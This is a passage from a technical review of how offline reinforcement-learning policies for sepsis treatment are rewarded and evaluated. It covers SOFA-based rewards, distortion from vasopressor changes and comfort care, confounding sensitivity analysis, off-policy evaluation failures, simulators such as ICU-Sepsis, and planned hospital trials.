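Vasopressor doses are part of the SOFA score. Under the original rules, a patient with a mean arterial pressure of 72 mm Hg on a small dose of norepinephrine gets 3 points for circulation. If doctors stop the drug and the pressure drops to 66, the patient gets 1 point. The total score falls by two, so the step counts as good even though the blood pressure got worse.

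Starting the drug has the opposite effect. A patient whose pressure is 64 without drugs has 1 point, which becomes 3 when doctors start norepinephrine, even if the drug restores the pressure. A vasopressor policy that learns from this reward receives an immediate penalty for starting treatment.

The best argument for including the drugs in the score is that needing them is a sign of illness. A patient who maintains a pressure of 70 only with norepinephrine is sicker than one who does so without it, and a score that ignored the drug would rate the two patients the same. Doctors also usually reduce vasopressors because the circulation is recovering. The score therefore describes the patient's condition reasonably well, but it can mislead when used to grade the latest treatment.

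Heparin doses don't enter SOFA directly, so the heparin policies avoid the most obvious form of this problem. But 75.0% of the MIMIC-IV patients and 57.6% of the eICU patients in Liu and colleagues' table received vasopressors. When doctors changed those doses, the SOFA score could change too, and that change would count for or against the heparin dose given at the same step.

Platelet transfusions could have a similar effect. In the same table, 47.5% of MIMIC-IV patients but only 1.1% of eICU patients have a recorded transfusion of some kind, so the size of the effect may differ between the databases.

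The smoothed score, cxSOFA, still jumps when norepinephrine starts. The intended formula appears to give 3 points plus 10 times the dose in µg/kg/min, capped at 4, so a dose of 0.05 gives 3.5 points. The printed formula never gives more than 1 point for norepinephrine, which is probably a misprint.

### When doctors withdraw treatment

Comfort care can make a dying patient's last hours look like good steps. Suppose a patient has 4 SOFA points for the lungs while on a ventilator and 4 for circulation while on high-dose norepinephrine. If doctors withdraw both treatments, the original SOFA rules allow at most 2 points for the lungs and 1 for low blood pressure, so the score can fall by five points shortly before the patient dies.

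Other components might reveal the decline, but doctors often stop ordering blood tests at this stage. If researchers carry the last values forward, the liver, kidneys and platelets appear stable. The −15 penalty applies only to the step before death, so an earlier step in which doctors withdrew treatment still counts as good.

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (August 2026) examined what policies learn from such records, using two models trained on MIMIC-III. MedDT learned to reproduce clinicians' doses from the patient's history, including earlier doses. HCT-RL had no access to earlier doses, gave less weight to common treatments and penalised unfamiliar ones.

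MedDT looked better by the usual measures. Its doses were closer to clinicians' (a mean squared error of 0.0098 against 0.0742), and its estimated value from fitted Q evaluation was slightly higher (65.29 against 63.43).

The researchers then changed the patients' lactate values and left everything else as recorded. High lactate is a warning sign in septic shock, and guidelines recommend using it to guide resuscitation. As lactate rose across 15 levels, HCT-RL steadily increased treatment, by about 10% overall. MedDT reduced treatment by about 15% at moderate to high levels and by less at the highest levels. The rank correlation between lactate and treatment was +1.00 for HCT-RL and −0.67 for MedDT.

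In another test, the researchers lowered patients' blood pressure in the input data, either alone or together with a faster heart rate and higher lactate. HCT-RL increased its recommended vasopressor doses more steeply when all three signs worsened. MedDT responded almost identically in both cases, and on MIMIC-IV it recommended lower doses for the patients with more signs of shock.

The researchers conclude that MedDT learned to imitate the withdrawal of treatment from dying patients. This is plausible, but they had no records of comfort-care decisions to confirm it. The two models also differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. Changing lactate alone may create combinations of values that no real patient has. The researchers also say that a policy can pass these tests without improving outcomes.

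Because the death rate per episode is low in the heparin study, comfort care can distort only a small share of the labels. Researchers could reduce the distortion further by leaving out the last day before each death or by excluding patients with recorded comfort-care orders.

### Training and grading on the same score

Liu and colleagues train their policies to lower SOFA scores, then grade them by how closely they match the treatment given in episodes where SOFA mostly fell or held steady. The policies recommend doses that preceded improvement in the training patients. If those doses also preceded improvement in the validation patients, they will be common in the good episodes, whether or not they caused the improvement.

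The validation patients are separate from the training patients, and it is normal to test a model on the outcome it was trained to predict. A good result on new patients shows that the algorithm has not just memorised its training data, but it doesn't rule out confounding, because doctors probably gave more treatment to sicker patients in both groups.

*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* reports that its learned policy had a significantly higher estimated value than clinicians' practice (p < 0.01). This comparison is completely circular. The researchers built the policy by choosing the treatment with the highest estimated value in every state, so it could not have scored lower than clinicians' practice by the same estimates.

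Using the same score for training and grading can also distort comparisons between rewards. A policy trained on cxSOFA has an advantage over one trained on the original score if cxSOFA also determines which episodes are good. Liu and colleagues allow either score for the labels but don't make clear which they used when comparing the two kinds of policy.

### From good treatment to a better policy

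The second inference would have a problem even if every label were correct. A policy gets credit for differing from clinicians in bad episodes, but the records don't show whether the treatment it recommended would have worked better.

Suppose a patient received heparin band 2 and got worse. One policy recommends no heparin (band 0), and another recommends the highest dose (band 4). Both doses are two bands from the one the patient received, so both have a similarity of 0.67 in the matrix. At most one can be the better choice, and possibly neither would have helped.

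Measuring how often a policy agrees with clinicians in good episodes has a related weakness. The policy can help future patients only when it recommends a treatment their doctors would not have chosen, and comparing the two treatments then relies on what happened to other patients who seemed similar.

### Can SOFA stand in for death?

Even if a policy lowered SOFA scores, it might not save lives. SOFA predicts death fairly well, but a treatment could improve the score without changing the risk of death.

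Randomised trials provide better evidence because they measure a treatment's effect on both SOFA and mortality. *SOFA and mortality endpoints in randomized controlled trials* (de Grooth, Geenen and colleagues, 2017) combined 87 trials in intensive care. The median trial size was 64 patients and the median mortality was 28%. For each trial, the paper compared the treatment's effect on SOFA with its effect on mortality.

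| SOFA measure | Trials | Share of mortality effects explained |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 87 | 9% |
| Score on a fixed day | 58 | 3% |
| Change from the starting score | 25 | 32% |

In many trials, SOFA scores were lower but mortality was higher, or the reverse. The association with mortality was statistically significant for the change in SOFA but not for the score on a fixed day. De Grooth and colleagues therefore recommend that future trials use the change in SOFA.

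This gives some support to Liu and colleagues' reward. Its undiscounted total is the overall fall in SOFA, which is close to the measure that performed best in the trials. The good and bad labels have less support, because they count steps in which the score improved or held steady, and none of the measures in the review does this.

The trials also give a rough idea of how much SOFA would have to improve to prevent a given number of deaths. For the change in SOFA, the fitted relation was

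$$\log(\text{odds ratio for death}) \approx 0.70 \times \frac{\text{difference in SOFA change}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

A treatment that improves the change in SOFA by half a standard deviation would have an odds ratio for death of about 0.70, reducing mortality from 28% to about 21.5%. The estimate is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the slope runs from 0.26 to 1.14.

The claimed fall in mortality from 1.83% to 0.74% corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.40. By the same relation, this would require SOFA to improve by 1.3 standard deviations, or about four points if the standard deviation is 3, which would be a remarkable effect for heparin dosing. The calculation assumes that the relation still holds when mortality is much lower than it was in most of the trials.

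One reply is that survival should not be the only goal. de Grooth and colleagues point out that reducing organ failure is worthwhile in itself, and that some causes of death, such as old age or severe chronic illness, don't respond to treatment. A policy that spared patients several days of organ failure could be valuable even if it saved no lives. But its developers should then claim that it improves organ function, rather than that it reduces deaths.

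Later work takes a similar middle position. According to *The SOFA score*, a 2019 review, the European Medicines Agency accepts a change in organ failure scores as an outcome in exploratory sepsis trials, and recent trials using this outcome have also reported mortality. *Association of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) components with mortality* (2022) notes that the score's designers did not mainly intend it to predict outcomes. Researchers became interested in using the score as a substitute for mortality partly because trials often fail to find a difference in mortality.

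The 2025 revision, SOFA-2, predicts death slightly better than the original SOFA. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* cites an area under the curve of 0.79 for SOFA-2 and 0.77 for SOFA. An area of 0.79 means that in 79% of pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the one who died had the higher score, counting ties as half. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* reports that SOFA-2 still predicted death when doctors measured it repeatedly over the first week.

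The main objections also apply to SOFA-2. Its components, listed in *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, still include vasopressors and ventilation. Vasopressors count only if the patient receives them by continuous infusion for at least an hour, according to the rules in *Prognostic discrimination of SOFA-2 vs. SOFA-1 and incremental information from cardiovascular scoring*. Dopamine alone at 10 µg/kg/min scores 3 points in the original SOFA but 2 in SOFA-2, so the same treatment would produce a different reward.

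The revision also omits the gut and the immune system. *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* explains that the score's developers had planned to add both but found that the available measures were not good enough. *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis and exploration of its extension* notes that the original validation covered general intensive care patients rather than sepsis patients specifically. None of this work tests whether a treatment's effect on SOFA-2 predicts its effect on mortality, as it would have to for SOFA-2 to replace death as an outcome.

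### Rewards from discharge summaries

The reward can also come from doctors' written accounts of a patient's stay. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses discharge summaries from 25,370 intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV. A language model read each summary and graded the patient's course from 1 to 5. Grade 1 means the patient died after a rapid decline, and grade 2 means the patient died after a long illness. Grades 3, 4 and 5 mean the patient survived with a poor, partial or good recovery, respectively.

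Three clinicians independently graded 150 of the summaries. The model agreed with them almost as closely as they agreed with each other, with a weighted kappa of 0.910 compared with 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The researchers then trained a reward function on pairs of patients with different grades. If $R_i$ is the total reward over patient $i$'s stay, the model's probability that patient $i$ had the better course than patient $j$ is

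$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i}+e^{R_j}}$$

The probability is 50% when the totals are equal and 73% when they differ by 1. Training adjusts the reward for each step so that patients with better grades get higher totals. It gives more weight to pairs whose grades are further apart and to pairs in which both summaries contain more information about sepsis treatment.

The resulting reward followed recovery more closely than one based on SOFA, lactate and survival. Its correlation with days alive without organ support in the first week was 0.48, compared with 0.30 for the SOFA-based reward. The new reward's correlation with mortality was slightly weaker (−0.57 against −0.63), as expected, since the SOFA-based reward includes survival directly. A discharge summary might also mention bleeding, a major risk of heparin that SOFA doesn't measure.

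Tan and colleagues also avoid grading each policy on its own reward. They test whether patients whose treatment differed more from a policy had worse outcomes, after adjusting for age, other illnesses and initial severity. For mortality, the policy based on summaries did about as well as those based on survival or SOFA. For recovery, the association was stronger, and the policies ranked in the same order in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, though the effects were smaller.

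These results are associations, as the researchers say, and confounding can still produce them. Adjusting for severity at the start doesn't account for what happened later in the stay. Tan and colleagues also found that patients whose treatment differed more from the learned policy received more fluid and vasopressors, and suggest that the policy achieves good results with less treatment. But if a policy usually recommends low doses, the patients whose treatment differs from it will mostly have received high doses.

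Whoever writes a discharge summary already knows how the stay ended, so a harmful dose may look acceptable if the patient recovered. A grade based on the summary also covers the whole stay, so the credit assignment problem remains. Discharge summaries describe more fully how well a patient did, but they don't establish whether the treatment was the reason.

### Sensitivity analysis for hidden confounding

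The E-value in the vasopressin study measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain a result. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, apply a similar idea to learned policies. They describe the strength of a hidden factor $u$ by a number $\Lambda$:

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \frac{\pi_b(a\mid s,u)\,/\,\big(1-\pi_b(a\mid s,u)\big)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)\,/\,\big(1-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big)} \;\le\; \Lambda$$

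With $\Lambda = 1$, the hidden factor has no influence on treatment. With $\Lambda = 2$, it can at most double or halve the odds of a treatment. If 30% of patients in a state receive heparin, a doctor who knows the hidden factor might give it with a probability between 18% and 46%.

This limit determines how misleading the records can be. The true probability of each next state after a treatment lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ times the recorded one, where

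$$\alpha = \pi_b + \frac{1-\pi_b}{\Lambda} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta = \pi_b + \Lambda(1-\pi_b)$$

Suppose that 30% of patients receive heparin and 60% of them improve, compared with 50% of the patients who don't receive it. The table shows the possible true rates of improvement for different values of $\Lambda$.

| $\Lambda$ | Improve with heparin | Improve without heparin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% |
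| 1.42 | 48–68% | 46–54% |
| 2.48 | 35–77% | 41–59% |

Bruns-Smith and Zhou's method chooses the treatment with the best worst case. It chooses heparin when $\Lambda$ is 1.42, where the worst cases are 48% with heparin and 46% without, but no heparin when $\Lambda$ is 2.48, where they are 35% and 41%. The less common treatment has a wider range because a hidden factor can distort its results more.

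The right value of $\Lambda$ can't be estimated from the data. Bruns-Smith and Zhou suggest choosing it by leaving out recorded variables one at a time and measuring how much the odds of treatment change. In sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, this gave 1.42 at the 90th percentile of the changes and 2.48 at the 99th. The method is useful only if the hidden factor affects the odds of treatment no more than the recorded variables do, and a decision to begin comfort care could easily affect them more.

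As they raised $\Lambda$ in the sepsis data, their method recommended vasopressors more often and little or no treatment less often. This change moves away from the bias against treatment, but they present it as an illustration rather than medical advice.

The method also requires hidden factors to be "memoryless", meaning that the patient's recorded state must contain everything from the past that helps to predict the hidden factor now. Brief discomfort that a doctor notices but doesn't record might qualify. A patient's poverty usually would not, because it persists and medical records capture it poorly. A comfort-care decision also persists, so it would qualify only if it could be inferred from the recorded state.

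Researchers can test for some of these problems by checking whether earlier states improve predictions of the next state. In the MIMIC-III data, the two previous states clearly did, so Bruns-Smith and Zhou added them to the current state. The heparin study's states contain only current SOFA scores, so they omit even the information that a patient's recent history could reveal.

In a simulation by Bruns-Smith and Zhou, this kind of analysis reduced the harm from confounding but did not remove it. The simulated patients had a hidden factor that influenced both treatment and reward. Always giving a moderate treatment had a true value of 0. The standard algorithm learned policies with an average value of −2.34, and the robust method improved this to −1.82 at best. Adding the previous state raised the average to −1.57, which was still worse than always giving the moderate treatment.

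Sensitivity analysis can show how easily a hidden factor could explain a policy's apparent success. In the earlier example of mildly and severely ill patients, severity changed the odds of the low dose fourfold and produced a gap of 25 points. With the same recovery rates, changing the odds 2.48 times would produce a gap of about 18 points, and changing them 1.42 times would produce a gap of about 7. A hidden factor about as strong as the most influential recorded ones could therefore produce gaps like those in the 2024 heparin study, even if the dose had no effect. Sensitivity analysis can't correct a reward that treats stopping a drug as recovery, or show that lower SOFA scores save lives.

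## Do these evaluations pick the better policy when the answer is known?

Researchers can't check an off-policy estimate against real records, because the records don't show what would have happened under the new policy. They can still test the evaluation method by including policies that should do badly, such as random dosing, and seeing whether the method ranks them low. They can also test it in a simulator, a computer model of patients in which they can calculate every policy's true value.

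### Simple baselines

*Position*, the 2024 review by Zhiyao Luo and colleagues, used simple policies to check evaluations on MIMIC-III sepsis records. It compared ten policies for fluids and vasopressors. Four came from offline reinforcement learning, one imitated clinicians, and five were simple baselines: random doses, no drug, the maximum dose, an alternating policy and one labelled "weight". The review ran 17,550 evaluations, covering every combination of the ten policies, nine measures, three rewards, 13 patient groups and five random seeds.

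The table shows results for all test patients, using a reward based on NEWS2, an early warning score for patient deterioration. Each step subtracts up to 1 point, depending on the patient's risk, and death subtracts another point, so returns closer to zero are better. The clinicians' average return was −4.39.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| "Weight" baseline | −3.78 | −0.30 |
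| DQN | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| CQL | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| No drug | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Alternating | −4.58 | −0.54 |
| BCQ | −4.58 | −1.54 |
| Maximum dose | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −0.51 |

Weighted importance sampling ranks random doses above clinicians and three of the four learned policies. Doubly robust estimation ranks giving everyone the maximum dose second, and it ranks all ten policies above clinicians, even the policy of no treatment. Three quite different policies have the same importance sampling value of −4.58, probably because the same few episodes carry nearly all the weight for each.

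The rankings also changed with the reward. Luo's group counted how often each policy came first on a measure. DQN came first most often with the NEWS2 reward, and CQL did with a reward for survival. With a SOFA-based reward, the policy that imitated clinicians came first more often than any learned policy. These counts exaggerate small differences, since a score of −3.78 counts as a win over −3.79, but they show that a single favourable comparison means little. However, CQL did better than imitation on nearly every measure in one group of patients, whose risk fell quickly but fluctuated.

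Luo's group traced part of the problem to the estimated behaviour policy. Its smallest probabilities produce the largest importance weights, but they were often the least accurate. Recalibrating the probabilities made the largest weights even larger, and some simple baselines still beat clinicians under all three rewards.

Later studies have used the same check. *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (Luo, 2025) used simple baselines to choose between evaluation methods for insulin dosing. In the language-model study by Pei and colleagues, random treatment had an impossibly low value by doubly robust estimation but a positive value by fitted Q evaluation. With +1 for survival and −1 for death, a positive value means more than half of the patients would survive.

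A check with simple baselines can show that an evaluation method is bad but not that it is good, because a method that ranks every baseline last might still pick the worse of two sensible policies.

### Simulators

Michael Oberst and David Sontag published the most widely used sepsis simulator, the Gumbel-max simulator, in 2019. It is named after the mathematical method they used to model chance. The simulator tracks heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. Doctors can turn antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors each on or off, which gives eight possible treatment combinations. The reward is +1 if the patient leaves hospital and −1 if the patient dies.

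*Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) used this simulator to test several estimators on 5,000 simulated episodes of up to five steps. The policy's true value was −0.268, but a DICE-type estimator typically gave −0.069. This kind of estimator calculates how often a policy reaches each state and treatment, which avoids multiplying ratios over a whole episode. On ICU-Sepsis, a simulator based on hospital records, the same kind of estimator gave 0.206 when the true value was 0.833. Survival there earns 1 and death 0, so the estimate implied that most patients would die under a policy that saves more than 80% of them.

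Fitted Q evaluation consistently erred in one direction on ICU-Sepsis, while ordinary importance sampling varied widely from one dataset to the next. The paper's new versions of importance sampling had small errors of both kinds. Confidence intervals can also be misleading, and *PERRY* (2025) uses the Gumbel-max simulator to check whether they contain the true value.

Simulators can also test whether early changes in a patient's condition predict the final result. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (2024) estimated a policy's value over 20 steps from the first few steps. In the sepsis simulator, its weighted method had an error of 0.03 after two steps and 0.01 after four. These results are encouraging for stepwise outcomes, but the method needs short-term data from patients treated under the new policy. It also learns from past records how early changes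 relate to the final result, whereas the heparin labels are based on the assumption that a falling SOFA score is good.

Other researchers use simulators to judge treatments. *EHR-MPC* evaluates its treatment plans in the same patient model it uses to make them. The paper acknowledges the concern that such a system may do well by exploiting the model's errors. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate model to each patient's record, but each record shows responses only to the doses that patient received. These simulators may give a policy's exact value, but only for simulated patients. Confounding in the original records can also carry over into the simulator.

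### Rarely given treatments

A simulator can depend heavily on assumptions about treatments that clinicians rarely gave. ICU-Sepsis, which Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas built from MIMIC-III records and published in 2024, has 713 patient states and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. They used the records to estimate what happens after a treatment only if clinicians had given it more than 20 times in that state. Only 2,238 of the 17,825 possible pairs of state and treatment (13%) met this threshold, so they had to assume the results for the other 87%.

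By default, the software uses the mean rule, which gives a rare treatment the average effect of the common treatments in the same state. It also offers a terminate rule, under which any rare treatment leads straight to death. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, published in November 2026, calculated policies' values (survival rates) under both rules.

| Policy | Terminate rule | Mean rule | Highest possible value | Chance of giving a rare treatment |
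|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy limited to common treatments | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0% |
| BCQ, limited to common treatments | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0% |
| BCQ, unrestricted | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 | 13% |
| CQL, unrestricted | 0.762 | 0.785 | 0.798 | 4% |
| Clinicians | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 | 48% |
| Random treatment | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 | 99% |

Random treatment is as good as clinicians' treatment under the mean rule and almost always fatal under the terminate rule. The mean rule inflates the random policy's results because it makes each rare treatment work like an average of the common ones. Choosing at random from all 25 treatments is then the same as choosing at random from the three or so that clinicians commonly gave in a given state. The random policy therefore benefits from clinicians' judgement about which treatments were reasonable.

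The terminate rule is unfair to clinicians because it counts any episode with a rare treatment as a death, even though a treatment may be rare because few patients need it. Clinicians gave at least one rare treatment in 48% of episodes.

The study's solution is to report both values as the ends of an interval:

$$V_{\text{terminate}}(\pi) \le V_{\text{true}}(\pi) \le V_{\text{mean}}(\pi)$$

The lower limit always holds, given correct estimates for the common treatments, because no outcome is worse than death. The upper limit requires an assumption of "no hidden benefit", meaning that rare treatments are no better than the average of the common treatments they stand in for. Without that assumption, the upper limit is

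$$V_{\text{terminate}}(\pi) + p_\pi$$

where $p_\pi$ is the chance that the policy gives a rare treatment at least once. This limit allows for the possibility that all those patients survive. For clinicians, it is 0.416 + 0.476 = 0.892.

One policy is certain to be better than another if its lower limit is above the other's upper limit. For example, BCQ limited to common treatments has a value of 0.8034, and unrestricted BCQ has an upper limit of 0.8015 if we assume there is no hidden benefit. Under that assumption the limited version is better, but only by 0.0019. Without it, the unrestricted version could have a value as high as 0.8382, and about 5% of that possible hidden benefit would reverse the result.

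The researchers applied this method to policies from 20 learning methods on 50 simulated datasets. Among comparisons in which at least one policy might give a rare treatment, only 6.6% had a certain winner without further assumptions. Assuming no hidden benefit raised the share to 46.3%, but half of the results that needed this assumption failed once the hidden benefit reached 9% of its maximum. Without the assumption, none of a separate set of 19 policies was certain to beat clinicians or even random treatment.

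### Checking the intervals against the truth

The researchers tested their intervals on a similar benchmark built from the Gumbel-max simulator, where they could calculate the true values. When they gave the benchmark the correct probabilities for common treatments, the method picked a winner in 152,237 comparisons and was right every time. A mistake was mathematically impossible in 110,330 of these, so the other 41,907, which relied on the assumption of no hidden benefit, are a more meaningful test.

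That assumption can fail. In another set of artificial problems, the researchers made rare treatments better than common ones, and 2,342 of the 3,459 results that relied on the assumption were wrong.

Real benchmarks also have to estimate the effects of common treatments. When the researchers did this in the sepsis simulator, 10.6% of the policies the method picked as better were actually no better than the alternative. Most of these mistakes came from comparisons between two policies that used only common treatments, where the method for filling in rare ones makes no difference.

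With 2,000 simulated hospital episodes, for example, five learning methods appeared to beat a simpler one, with average estimated values of 0.444 to 0.453 against 0.440. Their true values were 0.364 to 0.422, against 0.431 for the simpler one. All 89 of their apparent wins were wrong, probably because the five methods had favoured treatments whose estimated effects were too high by chance.

Allowing for this uncertainty makes wrong winners less common but leaves more comparisons without a winner. Across the sepsis simulator and the artificial problems, resampling the episodes reduced the share of wrong winners from 11.0% to 2.4% and the share of comparisons with a winner from 80% to 50%. Strict 95% confidence limits produced no winners, even with 10,000 episodes.

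Hidden information caused the most mistakes. Removing diabetes from the recorded state, while the simulated doctors could still see it, made 43.7% of the winners wrong, compared with 7.5% when the state was complete. Removing both diabetes and glucose made only 9.8% wrong, so errors don't rise steadily with the amount of missing information. The heparin study's states contain only SOFA scores, but these results can't be used to predict how many mistakes that causes.

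### Testing the good/bad comparison

No published study appears to have tested good/bad agreement scores against known policy values. Liu and colleagues evaluated their matrix only on hospital records.

A small simulator shows why such a test is needed. Suppose each patient receives one dose of a drug, either low or high. The high dose raises the chance of improvement from 80% to 90% in mildly ill patients and from 40% to 50% in severely ill patients. Clinicians give the high dose to 20% of the mildly ill and 80% of the severely ill.

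| Patients | Dose | Number | Improved | Did not improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | low | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| Mildly ill | high | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Severely ill | low | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Severely ill | high | 40 | 20 | 20 |

Always giving the high dose is the better policy, because 70% of patients would improve, compared with 60% if everyone received the low dose. But clinicians gave the high dose in only 29 of the 65 good episodes (45%) and in 21 of the 35 bad ones (60%). The O-gap is therefore −15 points for the high-dose policy and +15 for the low-dose policy. If each policy's worst treatment is the other dose, and the matrix uses average shares for each group, each policy's W-gap equals its O-gap, and the matrix picks the low-dose policy, which is the worse one.

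Weighted importance sampling gives the right answer, 70% for the high dose and 60% for the low one, if the state includes severity. The matrix gives the wrong answer even when severity is in the records, because it pools mildly and severely ill patients when it compares good episodes with bad ones. Comparing the two groups separately would fix this example, putting the high dose ahead by 11 points for the mildly ill and 6 for the severely ill. If severity is missing from the records, importance sampling also gives the wrong answer, estimating 58% for the high dose and 72% for the low one.

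A full test could use the Gumbel-max simulator, with the number of abnormal vital signs in place of the SOFA score. Since its treatments are combinations rather than doses, similarity would depend on how many of the three treatments differ. The test would have four steps:

1. Learn policies with Q-learning, BCQ and CQL, and add three baselines: the commonest treatment in each state, no drug and random treatment.
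2. Calculate each policy's true survival rate and true effect on vital signs.
3. Simulate many sets of 800 episodes, about the size of the heparin study's validation group, with mortality of 20%, 5%, 2%, 0.5% and zero.
4. Rank the policies by the matrix and by weighted importance sampling, and compare both rankings with the truth.

Each baseline needs a worst policy as well as a best one. If the best policy gives the most common treatment in each state, the worst could give the rarest treatment in that state. If the best policy gives no drug, the worst could give all three treatments together. For the random baseline, researchers could assign every treatment a random Q-value, which makes both the best and worst policies arbitrary. A good evaluation method should find gaps close to zero between these two policies.

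Researchers could lower mortality by changing the simulator's rule for death. In the original simulator, patients die when at least three vital signs are abnormal. Researchers could instead give these patients a probability of dying and gradually reduce it to zero, without changing how treatment affects vital signs. They would have to recalculate each policy's true value every time they changed the probability.

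Kendall's rank correlation would measure how well each ranking matches the truth:

$$\tau_K = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0. Twenty policies form 190 pairs, so a method that ordered 133 correctly and 57 incorrectly would score 0.40. The mean rule also scored 0.40 in the interval study's setting with 2,000 episodes and a low threshold for common treatments. Choosing its top-ranked policy there lost 75% of the possible improvement over clinicians, so 0.40 is not good enough.

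When no simulated patient can die, every policy has the same survival rate, so the true ranking has to depend on vital signs. Importance sampling with a terminal reward can't separate the policies, so a fair test would compare the matrix with importance sampling that uses stepwise rewards. Researchers should also study datasets in which patients could have died but none did, to check whether the matrix favours the policies that are truly safer. With 0.5% mortality, about 37% of datasets with 200 episodes would contain no deaths.

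The simulated clinicians should sometimes treat sicker patients more heavily, and some datasets should omit whether patients have diabetes. The matrix would be useful if it ranked policies more accurately than stepwise importance sampling as deaths became rarer, including under these conditions. If it ranked the most common treatment above policies with higher true values, it would be scoring policies higher for resembling normal practice. A good result would still need to be confirmed in a simulator with several doses of one drug, which would be closer to heparin treatment.

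### Tests in hospitals

No one appears to have published results from a randomised trial of a learned sepsis policy. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a May 2026 review, calls the lack of such trials a major barrier to using these systems. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) argues that the more immediate and irreversible a system's actions are, the more evidence it should require. By that standard, a policy that controls a drug pump needs stronger evidence than one that only suggests a dose to a doctor.

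The AI Clinician has moved closer to a trial. Its developers at Imperial College London first ran it in "shadow mode", in which the doctors on duty didn't see its recommendations and off-duty intensive care doctors reviewed batches of patient data instead. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to do this in two NHS trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals in England. Such a study can reveal software faults and unsafe advice, but it can't show whether patients would benefit, because nobody's treatment changes.

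The next study, XP2, was to put the system on bedside computers in four intensive care units. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, the study was to enrol 64 participants and test whether the system could work in real time before a large randomised trial. It excluded patients whose doctors had limited their treatment or expected them to die within 24 hours, which should avoid many of the comfort-care cases that distort past records. A copy of the registry entry, AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, gives a planned period of February to June 2023 but lists the study's status as unknown. No results from XP1 or XP2 appear to have been published.

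Researchers have also tested how doctors respond to AI treatment advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios to study the AI Clinician's effect on prescriptions. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* placed doctors in a simulated intensive care unit with six sepsis cases and gave them both safe and unsafe recommendations. These experiments matter because a policy's effect on patients depends on whether doctors follow it, but they don't measure patients' outcomes.

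A practical way to test a learned policy could be to substitute it for one of the two fixed rules in a trial of vasopressin timing. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Early versus late adjunctive vasopressin in septic shock* describes a plan to randomise 300 patients to one of two computer prompts. One suggests vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose is 10–20 µg/min, and the other suggests it at 20–35 µg/min.
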